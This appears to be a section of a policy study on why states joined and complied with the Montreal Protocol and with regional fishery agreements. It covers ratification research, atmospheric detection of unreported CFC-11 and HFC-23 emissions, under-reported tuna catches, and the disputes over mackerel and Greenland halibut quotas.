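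In fisheries, new entrants create a problem that the ozone treaties never had. Suppose five states each earn 15 a year from a depleted stock. They cut their catches for several years until it recovers, and then earn 20 each, or 100 in total. Two newcomers then join and the total is split equally among all seven, so each state earns 14.3. The original five are now worse off than before they cut their catches. If they had expected this, they might not have rebuilt the stock.

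The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization warns newcomers that its stocks are fully allocated, which protects its members' shares but gives a new fleet little reason to join. Boats from states that were not members, such as Panama and Mexico, have also come to the organization's area.

### Would states have cut anyway?

Murdoch and Sandler (1997) tested whether the Montreal Protocol only recorded cuts that states would have made anyway. They treated cuts in CFC emissions as voluntary contributions to a public good, and studied those that countries made before the Protocol required any. They found that these cuts fitted a model in which each country pursued its own interest, so the Protocol might have added little.

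Sandler and Murdoch also applied their method to the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur emissions in Europe in an earlier paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994). Countries behaved differently there, which they attributed to geography. The amount of sulphur that lands on a country depends on its location, whereas CFCs do the same damage wherever they are released. The method can therefore distinguish between different kinds of problem, which is a point in its favour.

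One weakness of the test is that it relies on the timing of the cuts. A government and its chemical companies have good reason to start cutting early if they expect binding limits in two years, so the treaty can cause cuts that are made before its obligations begin.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation between countries, and found that the Protocol had a real effect. To project CFC use without a treaty, they relied on an environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as a country gets richer. The Protocol deserves less credit if CFC use would soon have fallen without it.

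That makes the turning point of the curve crucial, but it is not firmly established. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) reports that Mason and Swanson found a turning point within their data in some versions of their model but not necessarily in all. Mason and Swanson also had to estimate countries' CFC use from the inputs used to make the chemicals. They ask the better question, because they compare the Protocol with a world without it, but their answer depends on what would have happened in that world, which nobody could observe.

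### Did states follow one another?

If Barrett's model is right, each ratification should have made the next more likely. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why Cooperate?*, tested for this influence using a correlated probit, a statistical model of yes-or-no decisions in which one country's decision can depend on another's. They rejected free riding as a motive for not ratifying. They also found little evidence that countries followed their largest trading partners, and concluded that most had acted without regard to what others did.

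Wagner (2016), in *Estimating strategic models of international treaty formation*, instead used ratification dates to estimate the direction and size of members' effect on other governments' decisions to join. In the model, each government decides in every period whether to join, and the net benefit of membership grows over time. Participation is a strategic complement if other members make joining more attractive, as in the ten-state game with a trade ban, and a strategic substitute if they make staying outside more attractive, as in a fishery. According to Barrett and Dannenberg, the estimates show that early ratifications caused others because of the trade restriction.

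The two studies disagree about the central claim of Barrett's theory, perhaps partly because they measured different things. A record of who ratified leaves out much of what the dates show about the order and speed of ratification. A government may also care less about any one trading partner than about the size of the whole market it could lose.

The dates on which states joined are also imperfect evidence of influence, because states can join at about the same time without influencing one another. Many developing countries, for example, joined after the parties agreed in 1990 to pay their extra costs. Unless a model allows for a sudden change like that, its results can make states that joined for the same reason look as if they influenced one another. Wagner's design tests for influence more directly, but its results depend more on assumptions about how the benefits of joining grew.

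Werth, Russo and Sanches (2024), in *Bandwagon Effects in International Environmental Agreements*, extended this approach to global environmental treaties between 1980 and 2020. Their model allows for differences between countries and for countries leaving as well as joining. Their simulations show how measures that make joining more attractive with each new member can bring about full membership sooner.

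*Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* covers 647 environmental treaties concluded between 1945 and 2015, and counts the states that joined each one after it entered into force. Each additional type of trade-restricting clause is associated with about 15 per cent more accessions. A treaty of average length and age is estimated to attract between six and seven later members if it has no trade clauses, and about thirteen if it has five restrictive clauses. Clauses that encourage trade have no clear effect.

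Those figures are correlations, and negotiators may put trade restrictions into the treaties that many states would want to join anyway. When the researchers control for the original members' total population, their estimate for an index of trade restrictions falls by almost half and becomes much less certain. Treaties with funding or technical help also attract more members. The study supports the view that trade clauses help treaties grow, but it has no new evidence on the Montreal Protocol.

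### Raising output before the baseline

The 1986 base year had ended before states signed the Protocol, but producers might have raised their output earlier in the hope of a higher baseline. Auffhammer and colleagues tested this using annual production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 from 1958 to 1987. They had no figures for most individual countries, so they compared the United States with the rest of the world, which in their data meant mainly producers in Europe and Japan.

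World CFC production fell by an average of 3.5 per cent a year from 1974 to 1982, then rose by 6.2 per cent a year until 1987. To find out how much of this was strategic, Auffhammer and colleagues estimated how each side responded when the other produced an extra tonne. Their equations allowed for national income and the price of oil, from which CFCs are made. They estimated both sides together, using three-stage least squares, because each side's output affected the other's.

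| Extra tonnes made in response to one extra tonne from the other side | 1958–1974 | 1975–1982 | 1983–1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Rest of the world | 1.06 | 1.69 | 1.78 |

Auffhammer and colleagues conclude that CFC producers anticipated the Protocol. Producers outside the United States became more aggressive, while American producers became less so. The researchers estimate that the net effect was about 200,000 extra tonnes of CFCs in the years before the treaty, roughly 1 per cent of all the CFCs ever made.

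The table supports that conclusion less strongly than the headline figure of 200,000 tonnes suggests, because that figure measures the whole change since 1958–1974. Most of the change had happened by 1982, before negotiations on binding limits began. Auffhammer and colleagues attribute that earlier shift largely to the 1978 American ban on most CFC aerosols, after which foreign producers moved into the market that American firms had lost. The change from the second period to the third is about an eighth as large as the whole change, and is small compared with the margin of error in an analysis of about 30 years of data.

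Auffhammer and colleagues argue that the 1986 baseline was unfair to countries that had acted early. The United States, Canada, Norway and Sweden had already restricted aerosols, so they had less production to count in 1986, while countries that had kept producing got higher baselines. Cutting by the same percentage was therefore harder for those that had already made the easiest cuts.

### Weighing the rival explanations

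National self-interest best explains why some states acted first. In prisoners' dilemma terms, a state whose own benefit exceeds its cost will cut CFCs regardless of what others do. The early aerosol bans show that some governments would act alone. Research cited by the OECD estimated that, by 2100, the controls would prevent 6,494 cases of skin cancer a year per million people in the United States, where the rate at the time was about 2,000. The estimate was published in 1996, too late to influence the original negotiations, but it indicates how much a single country stood to gain. This kind of self-interest doesn't explain why states with little CFC use and more urgent problems joined.

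Another explanation is that substitutes made the cuts cheap. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists reasonable substitutes among the features that made the ozone problem easier to solve than it looked, along with benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. In hindsight this is right. In 1989 DuPont expected methods that used no fluorocarbons to replace 32 per cent of CFCs by 2000, and by 1993 it had raised that forecast to 49 per cent. Texas Instruments redesigned its electronics production and saved more than $300,000 a year in cleaning costs.

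Governments in 1987 did not know this. DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, points out that no substitute was obvious during the negotiations and that companies expected any replacement to be expensive. DuPont had said in October 1986 that it could sell alternatives in volume within five years, but only with the right incentives. The Protocol helped to supply those incentives. Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, found that its restrictions led to a substantial increase in research and innovation on alternatives. Cheap substitutes were therefore partly a result of the treaty, and they better explain why governments later tightened it and why more states joined than why governments first agreed to it.

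They also changed what companies wanted. According to DeSombre, American firms expected stricter rules at home and preferred a treaty that bound their foreign competitors too. Firms developing substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals stood to gain customers in every country that joined.

The best evidence suggests that large developing countries joined because of payments. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the 1990 London meeting. India and China said they would join only if they received enough money, and membership rose quickly after the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. *Who will win the ozone game?* argues that developing countries could have bargained for more, and describes their ten-year delay as a source of instability in the agreement.

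South Korea is the best evidence that the trade measures led states to join. Its factories supplied 36 per cent of its consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals in 1989 and 52 per cent a year later, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected adapting to cost much more than the Fund would pay. But the threatened ban on goods made with CFCs put its electronics exports at risk, and it joined. Even here, the OECD lists other motives, including technical help and public concern about the ozone layer.

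The OECD concludes that money brought in India and China, and that the trade bans then made it in almost every other country's interest to follow. That is a plausible account, and it fits the tipping model well. The difficulty is that the data would look much the same under several others. In the ten-state game, three quite different changes have the same effect on the number of others a state needs to see inside before it joins:

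| Change to the game | Effect of joining | Others needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | *k* − 7.5 | 8 |
| A substitute halves the cost of cutting, from 4 to 2 | *k* − 5.5 | 6 |
| Each state that joins receives 2 from a fund | *k* − 5.5 | 6 |
| Each broken trade link costs 1.5 instead of 0.5 | 3*k* − 16.5 | 6 |

A researcher who knows only when states joined cannot tell which change occurred. In reality, all three came close together. The parties agreed on the Fund in 1990, the ban on exports to non-parties began in 1993, and substitutes were spreading throughout. Nearly every state eventually joined, leaving few non-members for comparison.

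Studies of ratification measure joining, and many countries joined long before they cut consumption. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption of CFCs and halons rose by 95 per cent in China and 193 per cent in India, though both had joined by 1994. The Protocol allowed this by giving them a ten-year delay in complying with its controls. Beron and colleagues found that free riding did not keep states out, but this is less reassuring than it sounds because a state could join and keep increasing its use for years.

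The Kigali Amendment comes closest to a separate test of the trade bans, because its own bans have not yet begun. Ten years after governments agreed on it, 89 per cent of the parties had ratified it. Ten years after the original Protocol was agreed, with its bans in force, 87 per cent of states had joined. Membership can evidently grow about as fast without an active ban. But the states that ratified Kigali already belonged to a working treaty with an established fund, and they knew that the bans were coming.

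## Whether the totals held: air samples, catch records and fish surveys

Governments report their own CFC production and their fleets' catches, so a state that exceeds its limit can hide the breach by reporting a false figure. Scientists have checked the declared totals against air samples, market sales, boat numbers and fish surveys.

### The slow recovery of the ozone layer

The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Measured amounts in the air have fallen much more slowly, because many of these gases last for decades and old refrigerators and foams still leak them. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the amount high above Antarctica peaked around 2000 and has since fallen about a third of the way back to its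 level before the ozone hole.

The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor test of the treaty, because it also depends on the weather. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, which NOAA (2026) attributes to an unusually powerful polar vortex, the ring of wind that traps cold air over Antarctica. That hole averaged 25 million square kilometres during its peak season, and could have been up to 3.5 million larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 level.

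An international team of scientists assesses the ozone layer every four years. The 2022 assessment projected that, if policies stayed in place, ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The executive summary of the next assessment is out and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to the NOAA Chemical Sciences Laboratory's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

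Some of the remaining emissions are legal. The Protocol exempts chemical feedstock on the assumption that only 0.5 per cent of it would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues challenge that exemption in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026). Feedstock emissions and space debris could together delay recovery by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The ozone layer could therefore recover late even if every party stayed within its limits.

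### New emissions of CFC-11

CFC-11 was used mainly in insulating foam. Parties had reported almost no production since 2006, and the limit for developing countries reached zero in 2010. The CFC-11 remaining in old foam and equipment, known as the bank, still leaked at a rate of tens of thousands of tonnes a year, but scientists expected that leakage to shrink.

To calculate world emissions, they measure the gas at remote stations and use a simple balance:

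*Emissions* = change in the amount in the air + amount the atmosphere destroys

Suppose the air destroys 100,000 tonnes of a gas each year. If the amount in the air falls by 50,000 tonnes one year, factories and old equipment must have emitted 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 35,000 the next year, they must have emitted 65,000. Scientists don't know the rate of destruction exactly. If it were 90,000 tonnes a year, the two estimates would drop to 40,000 and 55,000, but the rise between them would still be 15,000. Scientists can therefore establish a rise in emissions more easily than the level of emissions, as long as the rate of destruction stays steady.

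Montzka, Dutton and colleagues found in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that the decline of CFC-11 in the air had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that emissions had risen by 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year, or about 25 per cent. Simulations suggested that the true rise could be as little as half that, because changes in the stratosphere might have slowed the gas's destruction. But the difference in CFC-11 between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north, and CFC-11 was reaching Hawaii along with other industrial gases from the direction of eastern Asia. The researchers concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

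A year later, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) located much of the source in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which are close enough to China to detect separate plumes of polluted air. They combined the timing of each plume with wind models to estimate how much gas had come from each area. Emissions from eastern China were 7,000 ± 3,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and the increase came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

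That was at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise. The researchers found no significant increase anywhere else within range of the stations, but much of the world had no station near enough to detect one, so the origin of the rest is unknown.

Emissions then fell quickly. Montzka and colleagues (2021) reported a drop of 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 ± 10,000 tonnes, close to the 2008–2012 average. In eastern China, Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that emissions in 2019 were 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes below their 2014–2017 level. They suggested that prompt publication of the measurements and action by Chinese industry and government may explain the fall. The timing supports this, although air samples cannot show why a factory stopped.

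### What an air sample cannot show

Data from the stations near China could narrow the source to a province but not to a firm. In 2018, people at 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces told investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, that their companies used CFC-11 to make foam. This evidence identified businesses but could not establish how much of the gas they used. It was persuasive largely because the air measurements agreed with it.

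Air samples also measure emissions, whereas the Protocol limits production and consumption. If a factory puts 10 tonnes of CFC-11 into foam and 3 tonnes escape during manufacture, the other 7 may leak out over decades. Montzka and colleagues estimated that by 2020 the unreported production had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's bank, the CFC-11 still held in foam and other products. The top of that range is about eight times the bottom, so even a good estimate of emissions can leave production very uncertain.

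For the same reason, it's hard to tell when the CFC-11 was made. Sunyoung Park and colleagues found a clue in two other gases: carbon tetrachloride, which factories use to make CFC-11, and CFC-12, which they often make alongside it. Emissions of both from eastern China fell one or two years before CFC-11 emissions did, which suggests that CFC-11 production declined in 2017 and 2018.

The 2022 ozone assessment could not determine whether all the unexpected emissions had ended because gaps in the observing network were too large. Those gaps may widen, as WMO has warned that the ability to track ozone's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

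### HFC-23: 10,000 tonnes without an explanation

Under the Kigali Amendment, parties report how much HFC-23 escapes from their factories, mainly those that make HCFC-22, a refrigerant that is also a raw material for non-stick plastics. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026), from the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, compares those reports with the air:

| HFC-23 | Tonnes a year |
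|---|---|
| Generated in factories, as parties reported for 2024 | 23,809 |
| Emitted from those factories, as parties reported for 2024 | 1,003 |
| Emitted from all known sources | 1,500–3,500 |
| Emitted according to air measurements, 2022–2024 | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

According to the parties' reports, about 4 per cent of the gas escaped. If all the unexplained emissions came from the factories in those reports, the true share would be about half. Alternatively, some factories may be missing from the reports.

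TEAP looked for other sources and found only small ones. Making the chemicals for non-stick plastics may add 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year, using HFC-23 as feedstock about 26 tonnes, and chemical reactions in the air less than 200 tonnes. Measurement uncertainty cannot explain the gap between measured and reported emissions either. An earlier comparison by the Protocol's Scientific Assessment Panel put the gap at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes for 2023, so it has appeared in more than one year.

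China reported 938 of the 1,003 tonnes, from 23 factories. India reported none, and the United States reported 57 tonnes from ten factories. TEAP could not fully explain why average emissions per HCFC-22 factory varied so much, or confirm that every party used the same method. A low figure may mean that a country destroys the gas effectively or that it undercounts its emissions, so the reports do not show whose figures are wrong.

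Regional measurements help locate the source of emissions. Hyeri Park and colleagues (2023), in *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015*, used data from the Gosan station to estimate that HFC-23 emissions from eastern China rose from 5,000 tonnes in 2008 to 9,500 in 2019. Eastern China accounted for nearly half of the global mismatch in 2015–2019. The team thought known HCFC-22 factories were a more likely source than secret ones.

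Payments also seem to have affected emissions of HFC-23. World emissions fell from 13,300 tonnes in 2006 to 9,600 in 2009, partly because a United Nations climate scheme paid factories in developing countries to destroy the gas. As the scheme wound down, emissions rose to 14,500 tonnes by 2014 and peaked at about 17,000 in 2018 and 2019.

Scientists can measure a single factory's emissions if the government cooperates. *Effective realization of abatement measures can reduce HFC-23 emissions* (Rust et al., 2024) describes a test in which researchers released a harmless tracer gas at a Dutch plant and measured it at a distant tower together with the plant's own gases. Because they knew how much tracer they had released, they could work out how much HFC-23 the plant was emitting. In November 2026 the parties encouraged one another to share measured emissions, but kept this voluntary.

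### Tuna caught above the limit

Tuna do not mix evenly through the ocean as gases do through the air, so estimates of the true catch are rougher. ICCAT's limit for eastern Atlantic and Mediterranean bluefin in 2007 was about 29,500 tonnes. Its scientists multiplied the number of boats of each kind by their typical catch and estimated a total of about 61,000 tonnes. Members declared catches much closer to the limit. The scientists concluded that under-reporting had been serious from the mid-1990s to 2007, and that the true catch over that period could have been 50,000 to 61,000 tonnes a year.

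This method depends heavily on the assumed catch per boat. If the typical boat caught 10 per cent less than the scientists assumed, the estimate for 2007 drops by about 6,000 tonnes. But the assumed catch would have to be double the true figure for the fleet to have kept to its limit, so the finding that the fleet exceeded its limit is much more certain than the estimate of 61,000 tonnes.

The best evidence on southern bluefin catches came from market sales in Japan, which buys most of the fish. In 2006, independent reviewers compared those sales with the catches reported to the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna and found that fleets might have under-reported substantially for 10 to 20 years. By one widely cited estimate based on the review, 178,000 tonnes went unreported over two decades. That averages 8,900 tonnes a year, more than Japan's entire quota of 6,065 tonnes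 at the time. Japan disputed the findings, and outsiders could not check the calculation because the commission kept the review confidential.

Market records have some of the same weaknesses as air samples. Traders can keep tuna frozen for a year or more, so the date of sale does not show what year the fish was caught. A fish sold in Tokyo may also have been caught by another country's boat.

False catch figures do further damage because scientists use them to estimate how many fish are left. If boats report half their catch, the stock will seem to have produced fewer fish than it did, and the catch per day of fishing will look lower than it was. The next limit is then based on bad data, even if the members follow scientific advice exactly.

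Bravington, Grewe and Davies (2016) found a way around this in *Absolute abundance of southern bluefin tuna estimated by close-kin mark-recapture*. They compared the genes of about 14,000 fish to find parents and their offspring. Every young fish has two parents, so in the simplest version of the method:

*Expected pairs* = 2 × young fish sampled × adults sampled ÷ adults in the sea

If scientists sample 5,000 young fish and 5,000 adults and find 25 parent-offspring pairs, a simple calculation gives about 2 million adults. The full calculation allows for age, survival and larger females laying more eggs. Bravington and colleagues found 45 pairs and concluded that the stock was larger than earlier assessments had suggested. The samples came from fishing boats and farms, but the method did not require figures for how many tonnes anyone had caught.

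### The state of the fish

ICCAT cut its eastern bluefin limit to 13,500 tonnes in 2010 and 12,900 in 2011. As the stock recovered, members raised the limit to 36,000 tonnes by 2020 and have since raised it further. Because members benefit from larger quotas, the higher limits alone are weak evidence of recovery. However, the formula behind the current limits also uses surveys that do not depend on declared catches, including aerial counts of young bluefin and samples of larvae from the Mediterranean.

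Southern bluefin is recovering from a worse position. A 2023 assessment put its breeding stock at 23 per cent of the unfished level, up from a low of about 10 per cent in 2009.

Tuna stocks are now in better condition than marine fish stocks overall. The FAO's *Review of the state of world marine fishery resources* (2025) assessed 2,570 stocks and classed 64.5 per cent as sustainably fished. For the main tunas and related species the figure was 87 per cent, and the sustainably fished stocks supplied 99 per cent of the tuna landed. In 2006 the FAO found that more than two-thirds of high-seas stocks were depleted or at high risk of collapse, a finding cited by Lodge and colleagues, but those stocks included many species besides tuna, so comparing the two figures doesn't show a trend.

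Studies of the regional bodies as a whole are less favourable. In *Failing the high seas* (2010), Cullis-Suzuki and Pauly gave 18 of them an average score of 57 per cent for their rules and 49 per cent for the condition of their fish. The scores in the 2025 study that Mongabay covered were also low. These results are compatible with the good figures for tuna, because the bodies also manage depleted stocks of other fish, and a small depleted stock counts as much as a large healthy one in such an average.

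### How much credit quotas deserve

Before 2008, fleets exceeded the Atlantic bluefin quota by half or more, and it did not protect the stock. Catches fell sharply when ICCAT cut the quota and began to enforce it, and the stock then grew. This timing suggests that the quota helped, but at about the same time ICCAT's members also raised the minimum size for most bluefin to 30 kilograms, lengthened the closed season for purse seiners and introduced the catch document. Several good breeding years in the 2000s helped too.

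Comparing many stocks helps to separate these causes. *Effects of biological, economic and management factors on tuna and billfish stock status* (Pons, Branch and colleagues, 2017) found that introducing and enforcing a total allowable catch did more to rebuild overfished stocks than size limits or closed seasons. The analysis accounted for differences in value, lifespan and fishing history, but could not rule out that governments enforce limits best where they expect the fish to recover.

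Sharks provide another comparison, because tuna boats catch them in the same waters but the regional bodies limit few of those catches. *Seventy years of tunas, billfishes, and sharks as sentinels of global ocean health* (Juan-Jordá and colleagues, 2022) found that the extinction risk of tunas and billfishes began to fall after nearly six decades of increase, while that of sharks kept rising. Sharks breed much more slowly, so they would have recovered later in any case. But that does not explain why the risk to tunas and billfishes began to fall when it did, so better management is the most likely cause.

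A fish stock can be in good condition without national quotas. Skipjack, the most heavily caught tuna, is in good condition in the western Pacific, where the island states sell fishing days instead of dividing a tonnage. A total catch limit can also be set so high that boats deplete the stock even when they keep to it. Lodge and colleagues describe members raising the total to make room for developing countries because existing fleets refused to give up any of their shares.

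### From a broken total to a responsible state

Suppose ten states each have a quota of 10, and independent measurements show that together they used 120. They have exceeded the combined limit of 100, but any one of them can still claim to have used only 10. To show that a particular state broke its quota, the others need a separate estimate for that state that is accurate enough to rule out honest error.

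Compliance with the CFC-11 limit was unusually easy to check because the limit was zero. Any new production outside the few exempt uses was a breach, so scientists only had to show that some was taking place in eastern China, not how much China had produced. The rule on HFC-23 is harder to apply because it requires a party to destroy the gas "to the extent practicable". Even if a country's emissions were known exactly, parties could still disagree about how much of the gas its factories could have destroyed.

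Countries may legally catch some bluefin, so showing that one exceeded its quota requires an estimate of how many tonnes its fleet caught. ICCAT's 2007 estimate was good enough to show that the fishery as a whole had exceeded its limit, but dividing the catch among members required assumptions about each country's boats. Ozone scientists can at least check national reports against a world total measured in the atmosphere, whereas AI training leaves no comparable trace.

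## Disputes over shares and missed limits

Each government that fishes north-east Atlantic mackerel announces its own quota, so anyone can see that for years the quotas have added up to far more than scientists advise. In most of the well-documented disputes over shared limits, a state has openly taken more than the others accept, and the others have had to decide how to respond.

### Mackerel: quotas that add up to too much

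Six coastal states have mackerel in their waters: the European Union (counted as one state), the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland. Russia fishes the same stock, mainly on the high seas. Each autumn the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises on the total catch, and the coastal states then try to agree on shares. The law of the sea requires them to seek agreement but not to reach it, and a coastal state can refuse to let a tribunal decide the catch in its own waters. The regional body, the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), mainly regulates the high seas, where boats took 14 per cent of the catch in 2024.

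The dispute began when mackerel spread north-west. Icelandic boats caught 363 tonnes in 2005 and 112,286 in 2008, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). The Faroese catch rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011. States that had long fished mackerel claimed shares based on their fishing history, while the newcomers pointed out that the fish were now feeding in their waters.

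In 2014 the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed to take 49.3, 22.5 and 12.6 per cent of the total. That left 15.6 per cent for Iceland, Greenland and Russia, which caught 26 per cent that year. The deal lapsed after 2020, when the United Kingdom left the EU's fisheries policy. Norway's catch then grew from 211,672 tonnes in 2020 to 294,086 in 2022, and the Faroese catch nearly doubled.

Boats have mostly kept to the quotas their own governments set. In 2018, for example, ICES advised catching no more than 550,948 tonnes. Governments declared quotas totalling 998,000 tonnes, and boats caught 1,023,779. Since 2010 catches have exceeded the advice by an average of 39 per cent.

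By 2025 ICES estimated the spawning stock at 2.74 million tonnes. That was below 3.07 million, the lowest level that had reliably produced plenty of young fish. ICES advised a catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 70 per cent less than it had advised for 2025.

In December 2025 the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes instead. They took this figure from ICES's list of alternatives, where it was calculated using the usual rule for a stock that is low but not critically low. ICES estimated a 57 per cent chance that the stock would still be below the danger level in 2027 with this catch, compared with 50 per cent with the advised catch and 39 per cent with no fishing. One year at the higher total therefore added only modestly to the risk, although ICES warned that the forecast relied heavily on assumptions about young fish.

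The UK government's *Agreed Record of Fisheries Consultations* (2025) sets out the terms. The four first assigned themselves shares as coastal states, and then Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands transferred 5.19 per cent of the total to the United Kingdom. The deal also covers access to one another's waters, and Norway kept the right to catch much of its mackerel in British waters, according to the fisheries news site FiskerForum. A party that exceeds its quota loses the same tonnage the following year. The arrangement runs to the end of 2028, after which a party can leave on 12 months' notice. The four also asked ICES to test what would happen if they always caught 10, 20 or 30 per cent more than it advised.

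The four parties' combined share was 79.45 per cent, which left 20.55 per cent for the EU, Greenland and Russia. Europêche and EAPO's *Four-party mackerel agreement sidelines EU, rewards overfishing and creates unlevel playing field* (2025) states the European industry's complaint in its title. The catch figures partly support it. Before the transfers, Norway's share was 28.24 per cent and the United Kingdom's 25.36 per cent, almost exactly what each had caught in 2024. EU boats' share of the catch had fallen from 23 per cent in 2020 to 18 per cent. A state that holds back while others fish more can therefore catch less now and also have a weaker claim to a future share.

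The EU at first followed the scientific advice to cut the catch by 70 per cent. Its officials protested that the four had set a total 72 per cent above the advised level, according to The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it*. The European Commission's *Commission regrets lack of progress in coastal states consultations on mackerel* (2026) records that talks chaired by the EU on 5 and 6 March 2026 made no progress. On 30 March, EU ministers gave up the 70 per cent cut and adopted the other states' 48 per cent cut, according to Agence Europe's *EU limits reduction in mackerel fishing quotas in 2026 in North-East Atlantic* (2026).

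FiskerForum's *No let-up in mackerel management logjam* (2026) quotes a Commission letter that explains the reversal as a way to ensure a "level playing field" for European boats. The EU's restraint had lasted about three months. Under it, European boats would have given up a large part of their catch, and other fleets would have benefited from the fish they left.

| Mackerel in 2026 | Tonnes | Share of the 299,010 |
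|---|---|---|
| ICES advice | 174,357 | 58% |
| United Kingdom | 91,348 | 30.55% |
| Norway | 78,939 | 26.40% |
| Faroe Islands | 35,881 | 12.00% |
| Iceland | 31,396 | 10.50% |
| EU and Greenland together | about 85,400 | about 28.5% |
| Russia | 67,548 | 22.6% |
| Sum of the quotas | about 390,000 | about 131% |

The first four quotas follow from the agreed net shares. The figure for the EU and Greenland is what remains after subtracting those four from the 108 per cent that the Commission's letter gives for all six coastal states. Together the seven set themselves quotas totalling more than twice the advised catch.

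### Closing ports to Russian mackerel

The Commission blamed overfishing "particularly" on Russia, whose share of the total for 2026 was almost five times its share in 2004. This blame is hard to reconcile with ICES's figures. Russia took 9 per cent of the catch in 2024, and the rest alone exceeded the advice by 10 per cent. In 2026 the six coastal states' own quotas exceeded the advice by about 85 per cent.

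Russia was nevertheless easier to act against, because about 90 per cent of its catch had come from NEAFC's waters. The EU proposed limiting Russia to 1,495 tonnes there, or 0.5 per cent of the total, and every member except Russia voted in favour. They also banned their vessels from refuelling Russian boats that exceeded this amount or taking fish from them at sea. The European Commission, whose account is reproduced in Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026), also says that Russian vessels make more than 100 such transfers a year in the area without proper monitoring.

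Russia used NEAFC's objection procedure, so the limit does not bind it, but the other members are still banned from helping its boats. The EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland also closed their ports to vessels carrying Russian mackerel above the limit. The EU began doing so on 3 July and had turned such vessels away by 28 August, when NEAFC's measures took effect, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026). The European Commission was still urging the other members to apply the limit in their own waters. Russian boats can land their catch at home, so the measures probably make the fishing more expensive without stopping it.

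ICES advised a catch of just under 352,000 tonnes for 2027, up 102 per cent, because it now put the spawning stock above the danger level (Jonassen (2026), in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). The number of fish had not doubled. ICES normally returns to its usual rule once a stock is above that level. That rule had given 299,010 tonnes a year earlier, so the like-for-like increase was probably nearer 18 per cent. *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) described the same advice as an 11 per cent cut. That fits a comparison with the catch expected in 2026, since that year's quotas came to about 390,000 tonnes.

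The larger total gave negotiators more to share out, as it had for Atlantic bluefin. In October 2026 British fishermen and processors welcomed the advice but urged a wider agreement, according to *Industry welcomes mackerel stock increase* (Strong, 2026). *Retailers Warn Europe's Fishing Industry to Stop Overfishing* (Sturgeon, 2026) reported that European supermarkets were also pressing for a long-term settlement on mackerel and herring. Buyers can press every fleet at once, including those of the states that set the quotas.

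### Greenland halibut: an arrest on the high seas

The Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization set a catch limit of 27,000 tonnes of Greenland halibut for 1995. It gave Canada 60.37 per cent of this and the EU 12.59 per cent, which was about 3,400 tonnes for the EU. The EU objected and set itself a quota of 69 per cent, about 18,600 tonnes. If the EU had caught that much and every other member had taken its full share, the total catch would have been about 42,000 tonnes.

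These figures come from Canada's court pleadings, the main source for the account in *Canada, the European Union and Regional Fisheries Management in the North Atlantic*, by Franckx, Van den Bossche and VanderZwaag. In the pleadings, Canada also put Spain's halibut catch at 13 tonnes in 1989 and over 40,000 in 1994, and counted 48 European objections to the organization's decisions between 1985 and 1991.

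In May 1994 Canada told the International Court of Justice that it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over its conservation measures in these waters. Two days later its parliament authorized officers to act against certain foreign vessels beyond Canada's 200-mile zone, and in March 1995 the government extended the rules to Spanish and Portuguese boats. On 9 March officers seized the Spanish trawler *Estai* and arrested its master. Canada released the ship six days later against a bond of 500,000 Canadian dollars.

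The two sides settled in April. Canada withdrew its rules against Spanish and Portuguese boats, and both agreed to put independent observers on every vessel in the area. Later that year the EU received about 19 per cent of the total, far less than it had claimed but one and a half times its original share. Spain sued Canada at the International Court, which decided in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction. Spanish shipowners then lost a case in the EU's court, which held that past quotas do not entitle a company to future ones.

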